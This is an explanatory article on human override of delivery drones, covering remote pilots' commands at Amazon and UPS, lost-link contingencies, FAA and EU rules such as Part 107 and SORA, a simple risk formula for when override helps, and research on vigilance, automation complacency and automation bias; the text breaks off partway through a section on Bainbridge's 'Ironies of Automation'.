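# Human Override of Delivery Drones: When It Reduces Risk and When It Fails

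## What can the person supervising a delivery drone do?

Delivery drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry packages of a few pounds from a store or warehouse to a customer's yard. Software plans the route, flies the drone along it, releases the package and brings the drone home. A person on the ground, the remote pilot, supervises the flight on a screen and has the authority to change or stop it. Human override means any command that changes or stops the flight, whether it makes the drone wait in mid-air, turn back, land at once or cut its motors.

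Delivery drones mostly fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning the remote pilot cannot see the aircraft directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) permits these flights company by company, through exemptions and waivers, because its general rule for them, Part 108, is still a proposal. Much of the public detail about what remote pilots do comes from the paperwork for those permissions.

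Drone deliveries are already routine in some places. Amazon told CNN in November 2026 that its Prime Air service was flying nearly 6,000 packages a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands during the year. Alphabet's drone company, Wing, has passed 1 million deliveries and makes thousands more each day in six cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walmart delivery drones are set to touch down in Los Angeles* (2026). Wing's Walmart service can reach more than 3 million customers, according to Compton's *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities* (2026). Recent figures for Zipline, another of Walmart's drone partners, are harder to find, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported in November 2025 that Zipline and Wing had together made more than 2 million deliveries worldwide. None of these figures shows how often a pilot has had to step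 in.

### One delivery, from launch to return

Amazon's current drone, the MK30, weighs about 78 pounds and carries packages of up to five pounds. It takes off and lands vertically on six propellers and cruises on wings. The FAA's *Appendix B Biological Resources and Agency Consultation* describes its flight in detail and includes a written request for federal wildlife officials to agree that deliveries around Kansas City were unlikely to harm bats.

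Most of the decisions come before takeoff. Amazon's planning software assigns each flight, gives it a route and checks that the route does not conflict with the company's other flights. Once workers have loaded the package and the drone has clearance to depart, it climbs straight up to about 115 feet, tilts to fly on its wings and continues to about 200 feet, in less than a minute.

On the way out, the drone typically flies at 58 knots (67 miles per hour), so a customer at the edge of its 7.5-mile range is a little under seven minutes away. It follows a predefined path that avoids roads and public gathering spots, and it carries equipment meant to prevent collisions with other aircraft.

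At the address, the drone returns to vertical flight, descends to about 140 feet and then straight down to about 13 feet, hovers, and drops the package. This phase lasts about a minute. The drone cancels the delivery without pilot involvement if a person comes within 16.4 feet of the delivery point, according to the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026), which covers six planned Amazon sites in Florida. After a completed delivery, the empty drone climbs, returns to winged flight and heads home at about 345 feet, well above the typical outbound height. Over the depot it slows, changes back to vertical flight and lands on its assigned pad. The longest round trip takes roughly 15 minutes.

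The FAA's account of this flight includes no step between takeoff and landing at which a person steers, confirms the address or approves the drop, but a pilot is on duty. Michael Healander, who runs Airspace Link, a drone-traffic company that works with Amazon and other operators, told the Detroit television station WXYZ that a pilot monitors the MK30 in flight. The FAA's Florida document places a ground control station at every site. FLYING's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* describes a similar arrangement for Amazon's earlier model, the MK27, which the agency cleared for BVLOS flight in 2024: remote pilots oversee the aircraft while the onboard avoidance system does most of the work.

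It is less clear what those pilots can order the aircraft to do. In a letter about the MK27, quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, Amazon described a licensed operator who could recall the drone. The FAA's description of the MK30's flight lists no pilot commands. The available commands are better documented for UPS.

### A menu in place of a control stick

UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone airline, flies the Matternet M2, a four-rotor aircraft that also follows a route fixed in advance. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) sets out the company's supervision plan, in which the remote pilot can override the automated flight with four commands: Hold, Reverse Course, Resume and Emergency Land. The pilot can also make some use of landing areas the company has chosen along the route, depending on the control station in use.

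A pilot with a menu of commands picks a manoeuvre and the autopilot flies it, whereas a hobbyist with control sticks makes continuous small corrections and can steer around a branch. The M2's crew cannot edit the route at all. If a crane went up across the path, the pilot could stop short of it, turn the drone round or land, but none of the four commands would take the drone around the crane and on to the customer.

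A narrow menu of commands needs no continuous stream of corrections over the radio, and it gives a tired or hurried pilot fewer ways to fly the aircraft into something. UPS pilots previously needed a second-class medical certificate, and the company asked the FAA to accept the less demanding third class, partly because the M2 flies a predefined route "with limited pilot intervention selections." The FAA agreed. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main union for airline pilots, also noted that the pilot has little or no operational control, but was more worried about it. It argued that the operator must therefore show that procedures and a highly reliable radio connection will keep the drone in its assigned airspace and away from other aircraft.

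Before a UPS flight takes off, the pilot's job is mostly checking. The pilot has to make sure that somebody on site has inspected the aircraft, that the satellite-navigation signal is expected to last the whole trip, and that visibility is good enough (at least one mile in uncontrolled airspace). A pilot who is unhappy with any of this can keep the drone on the ground, which is probably the most effective form of control at any stage. Once the drone is in the air, the pilot monitors it. Under the exemption, the pilot must follow each flight's location on the "pilot interface," the FAA's term for whatever screen and controls the pilot uses. The FAA recorded that another carrier's display showed position, speed, altitude, heading, planned path and the state of the connection. If something unforeseen threatens people or property, the pilot must abort the flight. At the destination, workers on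 the ground handle the aircraft and its load.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers distinguish two roles for a person working with an automated system. A human *in* the loop must give input or approval before the system acts, while a human *on* the loop watches the system act by itself and may intervene. Most delivery drones are on-the-loop systems. In the UPS plan, though, the same drone can require its pilot for one task and not for another, so the label fits individual tasks better than whole aircraft.

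The pilot of a crewed plane avoids other aircraft by looking out of the window. Drones rely on "detect and avoid" equipment and software to find other aircraft and steer clear of them. UPS had earlier posted visual observers along the route to scan the sky and warn the pilot. Under the 2023 plan, a Raytheon radar on the ground would do the scanning instead and send what it detected to the pilot's display, once the FAA had validated the system.

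The display works by stages:

- An aircraft that the radar has merely detected appears in blue.
- It turns white when it enters the tracked airspace and its course is heading for the alert zone.
- Inside the zone it turns yellow, with a spoken "caution, caution," as long as the projected paths keep the two aircraft "well clear" of each other. UPS defined that as 250 feet of vertical or 2,000 feet of horizontal separation.
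- It turns red, with "warning, warning," when the projection no longer keeps them well clear.

The pilot may manoeuvre at any point in this sequence and must do so at red. The radar detects other aircraft, and the pilot avoids them by choosing from the same few commands. The UPS pilot is on the loop for navigation, since the M2 will follow its route whether or not anybody is paying attention, but in the loop for avoiding a helicopter, since the drone does not manoeuvre until the pilot commands it. The FAA prohibits the interface from relying on colour alone if any of the company's pilots has a medical certificate with a colour-vision limitation.

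Amazon put both detection and avoidance on the aircraft. The onboard system that the FAA examined for the MK27 finds planes, helicopters and balloons and moves the drone out of their way, and the MK30 also carries its own avoidance equipment. An Amazon drone is designed to be able to avoid other aircraft even if its pilot looks away for ten seconds, whereas a UPS pilot who does the same might miss the only prompt to act. However, the UPS pilot gets a colour and sound alert when it is time to act, while the Amazon pilot has to notice a problem that the aircraft's own sensors have missed or misread.

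### When the command link fails

Every override travels over the command link, the radio or cellular connection that carries orders to the drone and its status back to the pilot. UPS planned to connect its control centre by fibre, with cable as the first backup and cellular as the second. Field workers would talk to the pilot through a push-to-talk phone app, with a second method as a backup. The FAA required UPS to assess coverage and availability in each area before flying there, and to have a plan for monitoring the connection.

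Links still drop, and nobody can override a drone during a "lost link", as this failure is known. The drone must then carry out a contingency action, a manoeuvre it performs by itself when something fails. If the M2's main flight-management computer fails and cuts the link for longer than a preset time, the drone flies to the nearest of its pre-chosen landing areas and lands there. If the control software on the ground fails, the aircraft may still be within reach, so the pilot transfers it to a backup control station and tries to reconnect or land.

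For more serious problems, the M2 carries a parachute with its own battery. The aircraft deploys the parachute automatically when its fault-monitoring system detects that the drone can no longer fly within safe limits, or when the drone crosses the geofence, the software boundary around its route. The exemption's description of the parachute includes no role for the pilot in that decision.

Amazon calls its equivalent a "safe contingent landing." Unexpected weather, an obstacle, air traffic or a rare combination of system failures can trigger one, according to FLYING's article on the Texas incident. The MK30 switches from winged to vertical flight, scans the ground with its onboard sensors and picks a clear spot. A recovery team then collects the drone. Amazon tests this process by simulating failures, including in fog and with obstructed landing areas.

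Amazon claimed that the MK27 would land safely after a complete loss of link "without the need for any operator intervention," and called the aircraft "independently safe" in that respect. A footnote in the FAA's environmental assessment for Florida also calls the MK30 "independently safe." That description deserves some caution, because the assessment is mainly about noise and wildlife and the footnote gives no test results or failure rates. It does make clear that the drone is meant to be able to end a flight without help.

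Contingency actions and human overrides can produce the same movement, so a witness on the ground could not tell them apart. For example, the FAA's definition of "land now" in the UPS exemption covers an immediate landing "on command or automatically." The reporting rules do separate them to some extent. The FAA counts a hold, a return to base or an aborted mission as an "intervention" if a pilot orders it in response to traffic or abnormal behaviour, and UPS must report interventions within 24 hours.

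### Where the pilot sits

Under this arrangement, the pilot does not have to be near the aircraft. Amazon's Florida plans put the ground control station on the same property as the warehouse and the launch pads. UPS pilots had worked at one end of each route, with a visual observer at the other. Under its 2023 plan, UPS would move the pilots to a remote operations centre in Fisherville, Kentucky, where they would fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio. The centre would have several pilot stations and a supervisor who could assist more than one pilot.

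After the move to Kentucky, the pilot can no longer see the sky above the launch pad, hear a low helicopter or feel the wind rising there, and relies instead on the display, radar where there is any, and phone reports from colleagues on site. UPS did not expect the move to reduce staffing at first. A route that had needed one pilot and two observers would need one remote pilot and three observers, because somebody had to take the pilot's place at the pad. With radar, the company could drop the observers, but it would still need ground crew to inspect and load the aircraft.

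UPS planned to begin with one drone per pilot. A pilot who works entirely from a screen could in principle watch several, and the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Wing already allows one person to act as remote pilot for more than one drone at once.

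## Why is human override counted as a safety measure?

The basic argument for human override is that designers cannot anticipate every situation, and a person may be able to handle some of the ones they missed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this argument in a public explainer, *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). EASA wrote that when a drone flies a route the operator fixed before takeoff, it is "essential" for the pilot to take control in events the drone is not programmed to handle.

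Pilots can also get information that never reaches the aircraft. A police dispatcher can phone the control room to say that a medical helicopter is about to land beside a road accident, or a forecaster can warn of a squall twenty minutes away. The drone's sensors might detect the helicopter, but only once it is close. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) depends on this kind of knowledge. It requires remote pilots to keep away from emergency response sites unless the responders give permission, which a pilot can request by phone.

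One person can also stop a whole fleet. When the FAA consulted on design requirements for Amazon's MK27-2 drone, Droneport Texas wanted Amazon to test the drone's response to "ATC-Zero," an air traffic control command that the company linked to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022), the FAA answered that Amazon already had to show that the pilot could safely end a flight, for this or any other reason. If a faulty software update made every drone misjudge its height, a supervisor could ground them all after the first bad landing, while the software on each of the others might still detect nothing wrong. The case for human override is probably strongest here, since grounding a fleet takes judgment more than speed.

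### The arithmetic of a rescue

Pilots sometimes intervene when they should not, and an intervention can cause an accident of its own. To see whether override makes flights safer overall, we need to count both effects. Four quantities are enough for a simple version:

- *h* is the rate, per flight, of hazards that the automation misses and that will cause harm unless somebody steps in.
- *p* is the chance that the person rescues the flight from such a hazard.
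- *f* is the rate, per flight, of unneeded or wrong interventions.
- *q* is the chance that one of those interventions causes harm.

Without override, the risk per flight is simply *h*. With override, it is:

**h(1 − p) + fq**

The first term is the harm that neither the automation nor the pilot prevents, and the second is the harm that the pilot adds.

Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose the automation misses a hazard on 1 flight in 100,000, or 10 in a million. The pilot rescues 30% of those flights (*p* = 0.3), which leaves 7 in a million. The pilot also intervenes unnecessarily or wrongly on 1 flight in 10,000, and 1% of those interventions cause harm (*q* = 0.01), which adds 1 in a million. The total is 8 in a million, compared with 10 without the pilot, so override cuts the risk by a fifth.

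Override reduces risk whenever *hp* is greater than *fq*. With these figures, the pilot has to rescue more than one endangered flight in ten. At a rescue rate of 5%, the total risk would be 10.5 in a million, and the flights would be safer without override. The required rescue rate also rises as the automation improves. If engineers cut *h* to 1 in a million while *f* and *q* stayed the same, override would leave the risk unchanged even if the pilot rescued every endangered flight.

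The formula treats all harm as equal, which is sometimes unfair to the pilot. A pilot who orders an emergency landing and breaks someone's greenhouse has caused harm, but may have prevented a collision with a helicopter. The formula also covers only one flight at a time, so it leaves out much of the value of a fleet-wide stop, which might prevent dozens of accidents with a single order.

### Why the rescue rate is hard to know

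Even with a trained pilot whose job is to supervise the flight, *p* can be low, because a rescue requires several steps to succeed in sequence. EASA's guidance on drone risk, *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), divides the task of avoiding another aircraft into detecting it, deciding what to do, giving the command and executing it, with a feedback loop to check the result. Suppose the pilot and the system are reasonably good at each of the first four steps, succeeding three times out of four when the previous step succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%, which is close to the 30% in the example.

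The rate also applies only to hazards that the automation has missed, which are unlikely to be the easy ones. A company therefore cannot estimate the rate by counting how often pilots press Hold in front of an obstacle that the drone would have avoided anyway.

Operating experience will not quickly show how often pilots rescue endangered flights. At Amazon's recent pace of nearly 6,000 packages a day, a hypothetical hazard rate of 1 in 100,000 flights would produce about 22 endangered flights a year. If pilots rescued seven of them, the true rescue rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 55%. That is a wide range for the rate that determines whether override is worth having, and it assumes that the company recognised and recorded every case. In experiments, people often miss the rare failures of automation that usually works, which is another reason for caution.

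Pilot and software may also fail together, because they often depend on the same data. If a false satellite signal shifts the drone's calculated position by a hundred yards, the autopilot will fly the wrong line while the pilot's map shows the drone on course. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats two protections that looked separate. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) raised a related problem in its comments to the FAA: a drone that loses satellite navigation may also lose the functions that depend on it, such as its geofence and emergency plans.

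The same failure that creates a hazard can also stop the pilot's commands from reaching the drone. On the UPS drone, for example, a fault in the main flight computer can cut the command link.

Common-mode failures can remove most of the benefit of override. Suppose that half of the missed hazards in the example are common-mode failures and that the pilot can't rescue any of those flights. The pilot still rescues 30% of the others, so the overall rescue rate falls to 15% and the risk rises from 8 to 9.5 in a million. Override now prevents one accident in twenty instead of one in five, even though the pilot is as skilled as before.

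### The pilot's duty under Part 107

Existing rules mostly require that a human be able to intervene, without addressing how often intervention will work. In the United States, the general rule for drones under 55 pounds is Part 107. Its central provision on the pilot's role, *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* (eCFR, 2016), requires every flight to have a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible" for the operation and has final authority over it. The pilot must also be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules.

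This duty applies even when the drone flies itself. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, explain that a small drone on a fully pre-programmed flight still needs a command link so that the pilot can take direct command to avoid a collision or give way to another aircraft.

The FAA treats beginners similarly. Under § 107.12 in the eCFR (2016), someone without a drone certificate may generally work the controls only if a certificated pilot supervises directly and can take over immediately. In both cases, a qualified person compensates for a controller that the FAA has not certified, either a beginner or software. The comparison is imperfect because a beginner's supervisor expects mistakes and usually sees one soon, while the supervisor of a good autopilot may go months without seeing one.

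Section 107.19 does not specify how quickly the pilot must be able to act or require proof that the pilot would notice a fault. But it also requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, aircraft or property after a loss of control "for any reason." Commands may be useless by then, so the pilot has to meet this duty largely by preparing before the flight, such as by choosing a route that avoids a crowded playground.

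### What counts as autonomous in Europe

The European Commission's regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene." The sophistication of the software does not matter, so a crude drone with no radio would be autonomous even if it only flew in a straight line. A drone that found other aircraft and steered around them would not be autonomous as long as a pilot could call it back. Amazon's MK27 would not be autonomous under this definition if, as Amazon stated, a licensed operator could recall it.

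The EASA explainer uses "autonomous" in a more everyday sense, for a drone that can complete a safe flight without a pilot and cope with unforeseen emergencies with the help of artificial intelligence. A drone with those abilities and a working recall button would be autonomous by the explainer's definition but not by the regulation's. So when a company describes its aircraft as autonomous, we can't tell from the word alone whether anybody can stop it.

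A lost link does not legally turn an ordinary flight into an autonomous one. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions* excludes pre-programmed emergency procedures, such as an automatic return after the link fails, from the definition of autonomous operation. EASA's draft guidance, *UAS operations in the 'open' and 'specific' categories*, took a similar position on periods when emergency procedures leave the pilot unable to intervene. This is sensible, since otherwise a drone's legal status would change at every radio dead spot. But it means a flight can count as having human override during minutes when nobody can override it.

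The EU bars autonomous operation in only one of its three categories of drone flight. The regulation separates them as follows:

- "Open" flights need no prior authorisation. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and normally stay within sight, and it may not drop anything.
- "Specific" flights usually need an authorisation, for which the operator submits a risk assessment.
- "Certified" flights carry the highest risk, such as transporting people, and need a certified aircraft and operator.

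Autonomous operation is illegal in the open category but legal in the other two. EASA explained that autonomous drones need closer technical checks than the open category provides for. The ban has little effect on delivery companies, because a typical delivery flight leaves the pilot's sight and so cannot qualify for the open category.

The European Commission requires operators in the specific category to name a remote pilot for each flight or, for an autonomous operation, to allocate the pilot's responsibilities in some other way. Those responsibilities include avoiding crewed aircraft and ending a flight that may endanger people, animals, property or the environment. A company may therefore operate without a remote pilot, but it must still establish how the decision to end a flight is made.

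Operators have less freedom under the EU's two standard scenarios, which are sets of conditions that let them submit a declaration instead of applying for authorisation. The pilot may operate only one drone at a time and must be able to maintain control of it, except during a lost link. If the drone seems likely to leave its permitted airspace altogether, the pilot must trigger the system that ends the flight. The scenario for BVLOS flights is of little use for home delivery because the drone must stay within two kilometres of the pilot and over ground that the operator controls.

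The regulation's definition of "geo-awareness" also relies on a person. This function detects when a drone may be about to breach airspace limits and alerts the pilot, who is supposed to take "immediate and effective action."

### How SORA gives credit for people

Operators can do the risk assessment with a ten-step method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, and EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), SORA is an "acceptable means of compliance," a recognised way of satisfying the law.

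EASA's version starts from safety targets. On the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, it is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. The operator rates the ground risk by the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the air risk by how often the drone would be likely to meet a crewed aircraft. Together, the ratings give an assurance level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence that the operation will stay in control.

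SORA defines "in control" by the remote crew's ability to manage the situation so that nobody on the ground or aboard another aircraft is in immediate danger. The crew has lost control if the outcome "highly relies on providence" or if the crew's contingency procedures cannot handle the problem. An unplanned flight termination also counts as a loss of control, even inside the permitted airspace. This applies to a pilot who cuts the motors over an empty field, even if doing so prevents an injury.

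SORA also gives operators credit for people watching the sky. If the pilot or a chain of observers can always see the drone, the operator may lower the initial air risk by one class, though never to the lowest. EASA allows this because the crew "is assumed to have the ability to assess other aircraft activity." But operators must assume that an observer cannot detect traffic more than two nautical miles away, and a message between observer and pilot should take less than 15 seconds.

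This credit can change who checks the drone. An operation with a ground risk of 4 and an air risk of "c," the second highest of four classes, falls under level IV, for which EASA must verify the drone's design. If the operator posts observers along the route, the air risk drops to "b" and the operation to level III, where the national authority may accept a statement from the designer instead. EASA must still verify some features, including the system that keeps the drone inside its area, if the operator claims the highest robustness for them. But much of the drone can go without an independent check because of an assumption about human eyesight.

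A delivery pilot who watches a screen does not earn the same credit. For BVLOS flights without observers, the operator must meet performance requirements for detecting and avoiding traffic that become stricter as the air risk rises. The pilot may still help meet them, because at the low and medium levels EASA expects operators to use equipment that helps a remote pilot detect other aircraft.

Operators using SORA have to consider human error and the design of the pilot's interface, and EASA accepts that some highly automated drones may fly without a human being able to intervene. SORA gives less guidance on fleets. It does not yet cover collisions between two drones, although EASA recommends checking for common-mode failures when several drones fly relative to one another, as in light shows.

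### What the FAA required of Amazon's MK27-2

The FAA defined the pilot's powers more exactly in its 2022 criteria for Amazon's MK27-2 drone. Amazon had applied for a type certificate, which is the agency's approval of an aircraft design. The drone weighed up to 89 pounds, too heavy for Part 107, and Amazon proposed that one pilot operate as many as 20 of them. Amazon had to show by test that the pilot could safely end a flight, re-route the drone in the air, and regain control after a lost link, and that the drone could safely abort a takeoff or landing.

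Commenters disagreed about whether these powers had to belong to a person. Honeywell, which makes aviation equipment, asked the FAA to accept either the pilot or an automated system, since detect-and-avoid equipment and onboard autonomy could also end or re-route a flight. ALPA wanted the pilot to be able to override any pre-programming without delay. Another commenter thought a pilot who could end the flight didn't need the power to re-route it.

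The FAA still required that the pilot be able both to end a flight and to re-route it. It explained that ending a flight brings the drone to the ground immediately, while re-routing lets it avoid a conflict and continue. In response to Honeywell's suggestion, the FAA reasoned that the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and so must be able to order any action needed for safety.

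This is a good argument about responsibility but a weaker one about safety. It would be unfair to blame someone for an aircraft they could not command. But Honeywell had asked whether equipment could do the job, and the FAA's reply did not compare equipment with a person.

The FAA also required Amazon to guard against accidental commands that would end a flight or release the cargo. In the formula, the power to intervene should raise *p*, and the guard should lower *f*. The two can conflict, because a confirmation box might stop an accidental command but would also delay a pilot who had two seconds to act.

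Some of the required tests did relate to how well pilots would cope. Amazon had to run these tests with the highest proposed number of drones per pilot, and passing could not depend on exceptional pilot skill or alertness. It also had to simulate likely failures at the most critical point of the flight, including the loss of a propulsion unit, the control link, satellite navigation or the control station. The drone failed the test if it went out of control or left its permitted area.

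ALPA still worried that interference with satellite navigation or an unexpected gust could leave several drones needing help at once. It argued that the chance of this must be "extremely remote." The FAA did not adopt that standard and replied that the minimum reliability would depend on the operation Amazon proposed.

The criteria do much less to address the opposite problem, a pilot with too little to do. ALPA, Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and two individuals asked for rules on the control station, including design requirements to reduce the harm from long periods of low workload. They also wanted rules on displays, alerts and the transfer of control between pilots. EASA, however, commented that the FAA's proposed list of information for the pilot was already too prescriptive for highly automated drones.

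The FAA responded by removing the control station from the design it was certifying. It had decided that type certificates for such drones should cover only the aircraft, so it replaced the proposed section on the station with one on the data the drone must send to the ground. Amazon would have to supply specifications for the station, including its alerts, and the FAA could add conditions later when it approved actual operations. The agency did not discuss low workload in its reply, and the final criteria contain no requirement about it. The European Commission's regulation comes a little closer to addressing it by requiring drone operators in the specific category to use interfaces that minimise pilot error and do not cause unreasonable fatigue, though a well-rested pilot can still stop paying attention.

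The FAA's rule on alertness prevented Amazon from relying on unusually vigilant pilots to pass the tests, but it does not fill this gap. Even an average pilot is likely to expect trouble during a certification flight, and has much less reason to expect it after watching four hours of uneventful deliveries.

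## Do people notice when reliable automation fails?

A remote pilot must notice that something is wrong before they can rescue a flight. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, and most of their experiments suggest that people often miss the rare failures of a system that usually works, especially when they have other tasks. How badly this affects delivery pilots is much less certain, because many of the participants were students using simulators, and the failures were far more frequent than they would be in a working control room.

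### Watching for a rare signal

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for a rare signal. British military personnel watched a clock-like device whose pointer normally moved one step at a time, and had to spot an occasional double step. According to a short history of the research by Noyes, participants typically detected fewer double steps the longer they watched, and took longer to detect them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Mackworth could reduce it with shorter work periods, breaks and feedback, and for a short time with amphetamines.

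Seeing a double step takes no special skill, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the decline. Much of what a delivery pilot has to spot is just as easy to see. A drone that has stopped moving on the map, or is drifting away from its planned route, is obvious to anyone looking at it.

Grier and colleagues (2003) argued that sustained watching takes real mental effort, challenging the traditional view that vigilance tasks are tedious and undemanding. If they are right, boredom may not explain the decline, and even a conscientious pilot cannot prevent it just by deciding to stay alert.

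*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary from the University of Chichester that presents no new data, makes the stronger claim that perfect vigilance is impossible. That may well be true, but an imperfect pilot can still be useful. In the earlier worked example, a pilot who rescued only three in ten endangered flights cut the overall risk by a fifth.

Researchers also disagree about whether vigilance would decline as much outside the laboratory. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) describe two positions. Peter Hancock attributed the decline to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and which workplaces need not copy. Joel Warm and his colleagues thought better displays would not solve the problem, because automation leaves people watching a system they used to control. Warm's group also found that vigilance declined in a study of a drone-control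 task.

Hancock's view is more encouraging for a delivery company because it implies that redesigning the screens could fix much of the problem. But a map of drones following preset lines for hours may be no more engaging than Mackworth's clock. Wohleber and colleagues add that military drone missions are often monotonous enough to leave operators tired, bored and easily distracted.

Real emergencies are also much rarer than laboratory signals. Grier and colleagues put the usual laboratory rate at 2% to 5% of displayed events. If one delivery in 10,000 ran into a real emergency, and each flight counted as one event, emergencies would be 200 to 500 times rarer than laboratory signals. Researchers use frequent signals because an experiment with realistically rare ones would produce almost no data. Participants probably detect more of these frequent signals than they would of rare ones, because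 people tend to look less carefully for something they do not expect to find.

### Other tasks and steady automation

Mackworth's participants had no help from a computer. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiments (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993), an automated system did most of the monitoring, and people had to catch what it missed.

Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The automation did not detect every malfunction, and the researchers varied the proportion it detected. This proportion stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

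Parasuraman and colleagues found that after about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than participants whose automation varied in reliability. They called this complacency. Later researchers use "automation complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system less well because it has been reliable. The effect is strongest when the person has other tasks.

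The experiment suggests that people stop checking a system once its behaviour has become predictable. It does not show that they watch a system less carefully simply because it fails less often, since the main comparison was between steady and changing reliability. Delivery drones are among the most predictable automated systems. A pilot may see several hundred flights return without any problem, which gives them no reason to look more closely at the next one.

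When monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures, but in the busier version their attention was often on the tracking and the fuel.

This result is reassuring for a pilot who supervises one drone and does nothing else, but less so for one who supervises several, answers calls from the launch pad and watches the weather. Even the single-drone pilot could experience the vigilance decrement, since Mackworth's participants had only one task and still got worse. Each of the 1993 sessions lasted half an hour, a small part of a working shift.

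### Missing prompts and wrong ones

People may also rely on an automated system's prompts instead of checking other evidence, which is called automation bias. It can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the system gave no prompt, such as when a pilot overlooks a drone whose position has not changed for a minute because no alarm has sounded. A commission error is following a wrong prompt despite better evidence, such as when a pilot orders a landing at a site the software recommends even though a colleague has just phoned to say that people are standing on it.

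Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both kinds of error. They gave 80 student volunteers a simulated flight. Half had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and the other half relied on the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), students with a computer aid had a much lower response rate than those who used only the instruments. The aided students missed events when the computer did not report them. They also followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and other indicators that were always correct.

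The experiment undermines a common assumption about override, that a person and an automated monitor will together catch more problems than either would alone. The students with the aid had all the instruments the other students had, but they seem to have relied on the computer instead of looking at them. This doesn't mean delivery companies should remove the software. Without it, people would have to watch thousands of flights a day from raw instrument readings, which nobody could do, and the drones would still be flying themselves.

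Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that the two problems, which most researchers had treated separately, overlap and that attention is central to both. People turn their attention elsewhere when an automated system appears to be handling a task. How the automation fails largely determines whether they then miss a fault that triggers no alert or accept a bad recommendation.

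Researchers have found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They found that automation bias also affects both groups, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. The bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a second pilot in the control room may not help much if both are waiting for the same alarm.

"Simple practice" here means doing more of the same work, so training that deliberately exposes people to failures may still help. Ordinary experience doesn't help delivery pilots because it consists mainly of flights on which nothing goes wrong.

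### Is "complacency" the right word?

The word "complacency" suggests that the person is at fault, and several researchers think this is often unfair. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that anyone monitoring several things has to choose where to look, and that it is sensible to look less often at whatever rarely changes. In their view, a person is complacent only if they look less often than an ideal observer would. Even an ideal observer will miss some failures, because some begin and end between glances.

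Suppose a pilot sensibly glances at a drone's battery reading once a minute, and a fault shows up in that reading for only 15 seconds before the battery fails. The pilot will catch the fault about one time in four and miss it the rest of the time, despite doing nothing wrong.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected more broadly that complacency is a folk explanation, one that renames an error without explaining it. For example, an investigator might conclude that a pilot missed a fault because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the fault. It is hard to imagine an accident that would disprove such an explanation.

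Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly objected to the term "over-reliance," which they thought could lead organisations to the wrong remedy. An organisation that blames its staff for relying too much on a computer will probably retrain them or rewrite the procedures, and neither will help if the errors have another cause. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the whole discipline, which tends to treat the variability of human performance as a liability. The paper argues that few of its own solutions would work without that variability.

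Circularity is a strong objection to accident reports but not to the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues found that performance differed between groups that had the same tasks but automation that behaved differently. They did not infer complacency from a single missed failure.

Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard is harder to meet, because someone must work out how often people ought to look. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a similar flight simulation by assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment, the researchers found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties. This gives some support to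 the idea of complacency, but the result depends on the penalties the researchers chose. Participants might score better if neglecting the fuel carried a larger penalty.

The dispute matters less for the safety of delivery drones than for what the company should do about missed faults. Flights are in equal danger whether the pilot who misses three faults out of four is lazy or entirely sensible. Telling a lazy pilot to pay more attention might help, but a sensible pilot has no attention to spare and can watch the battery more closely only by watching something else less.

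### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) raised a more basic doubt about whether people can supervise automation at all. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to automate them out of the system, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. EASA presents the same arrangement as a benefit when it argues for a remote pilot who takes over when events go beyond the drone's programming.

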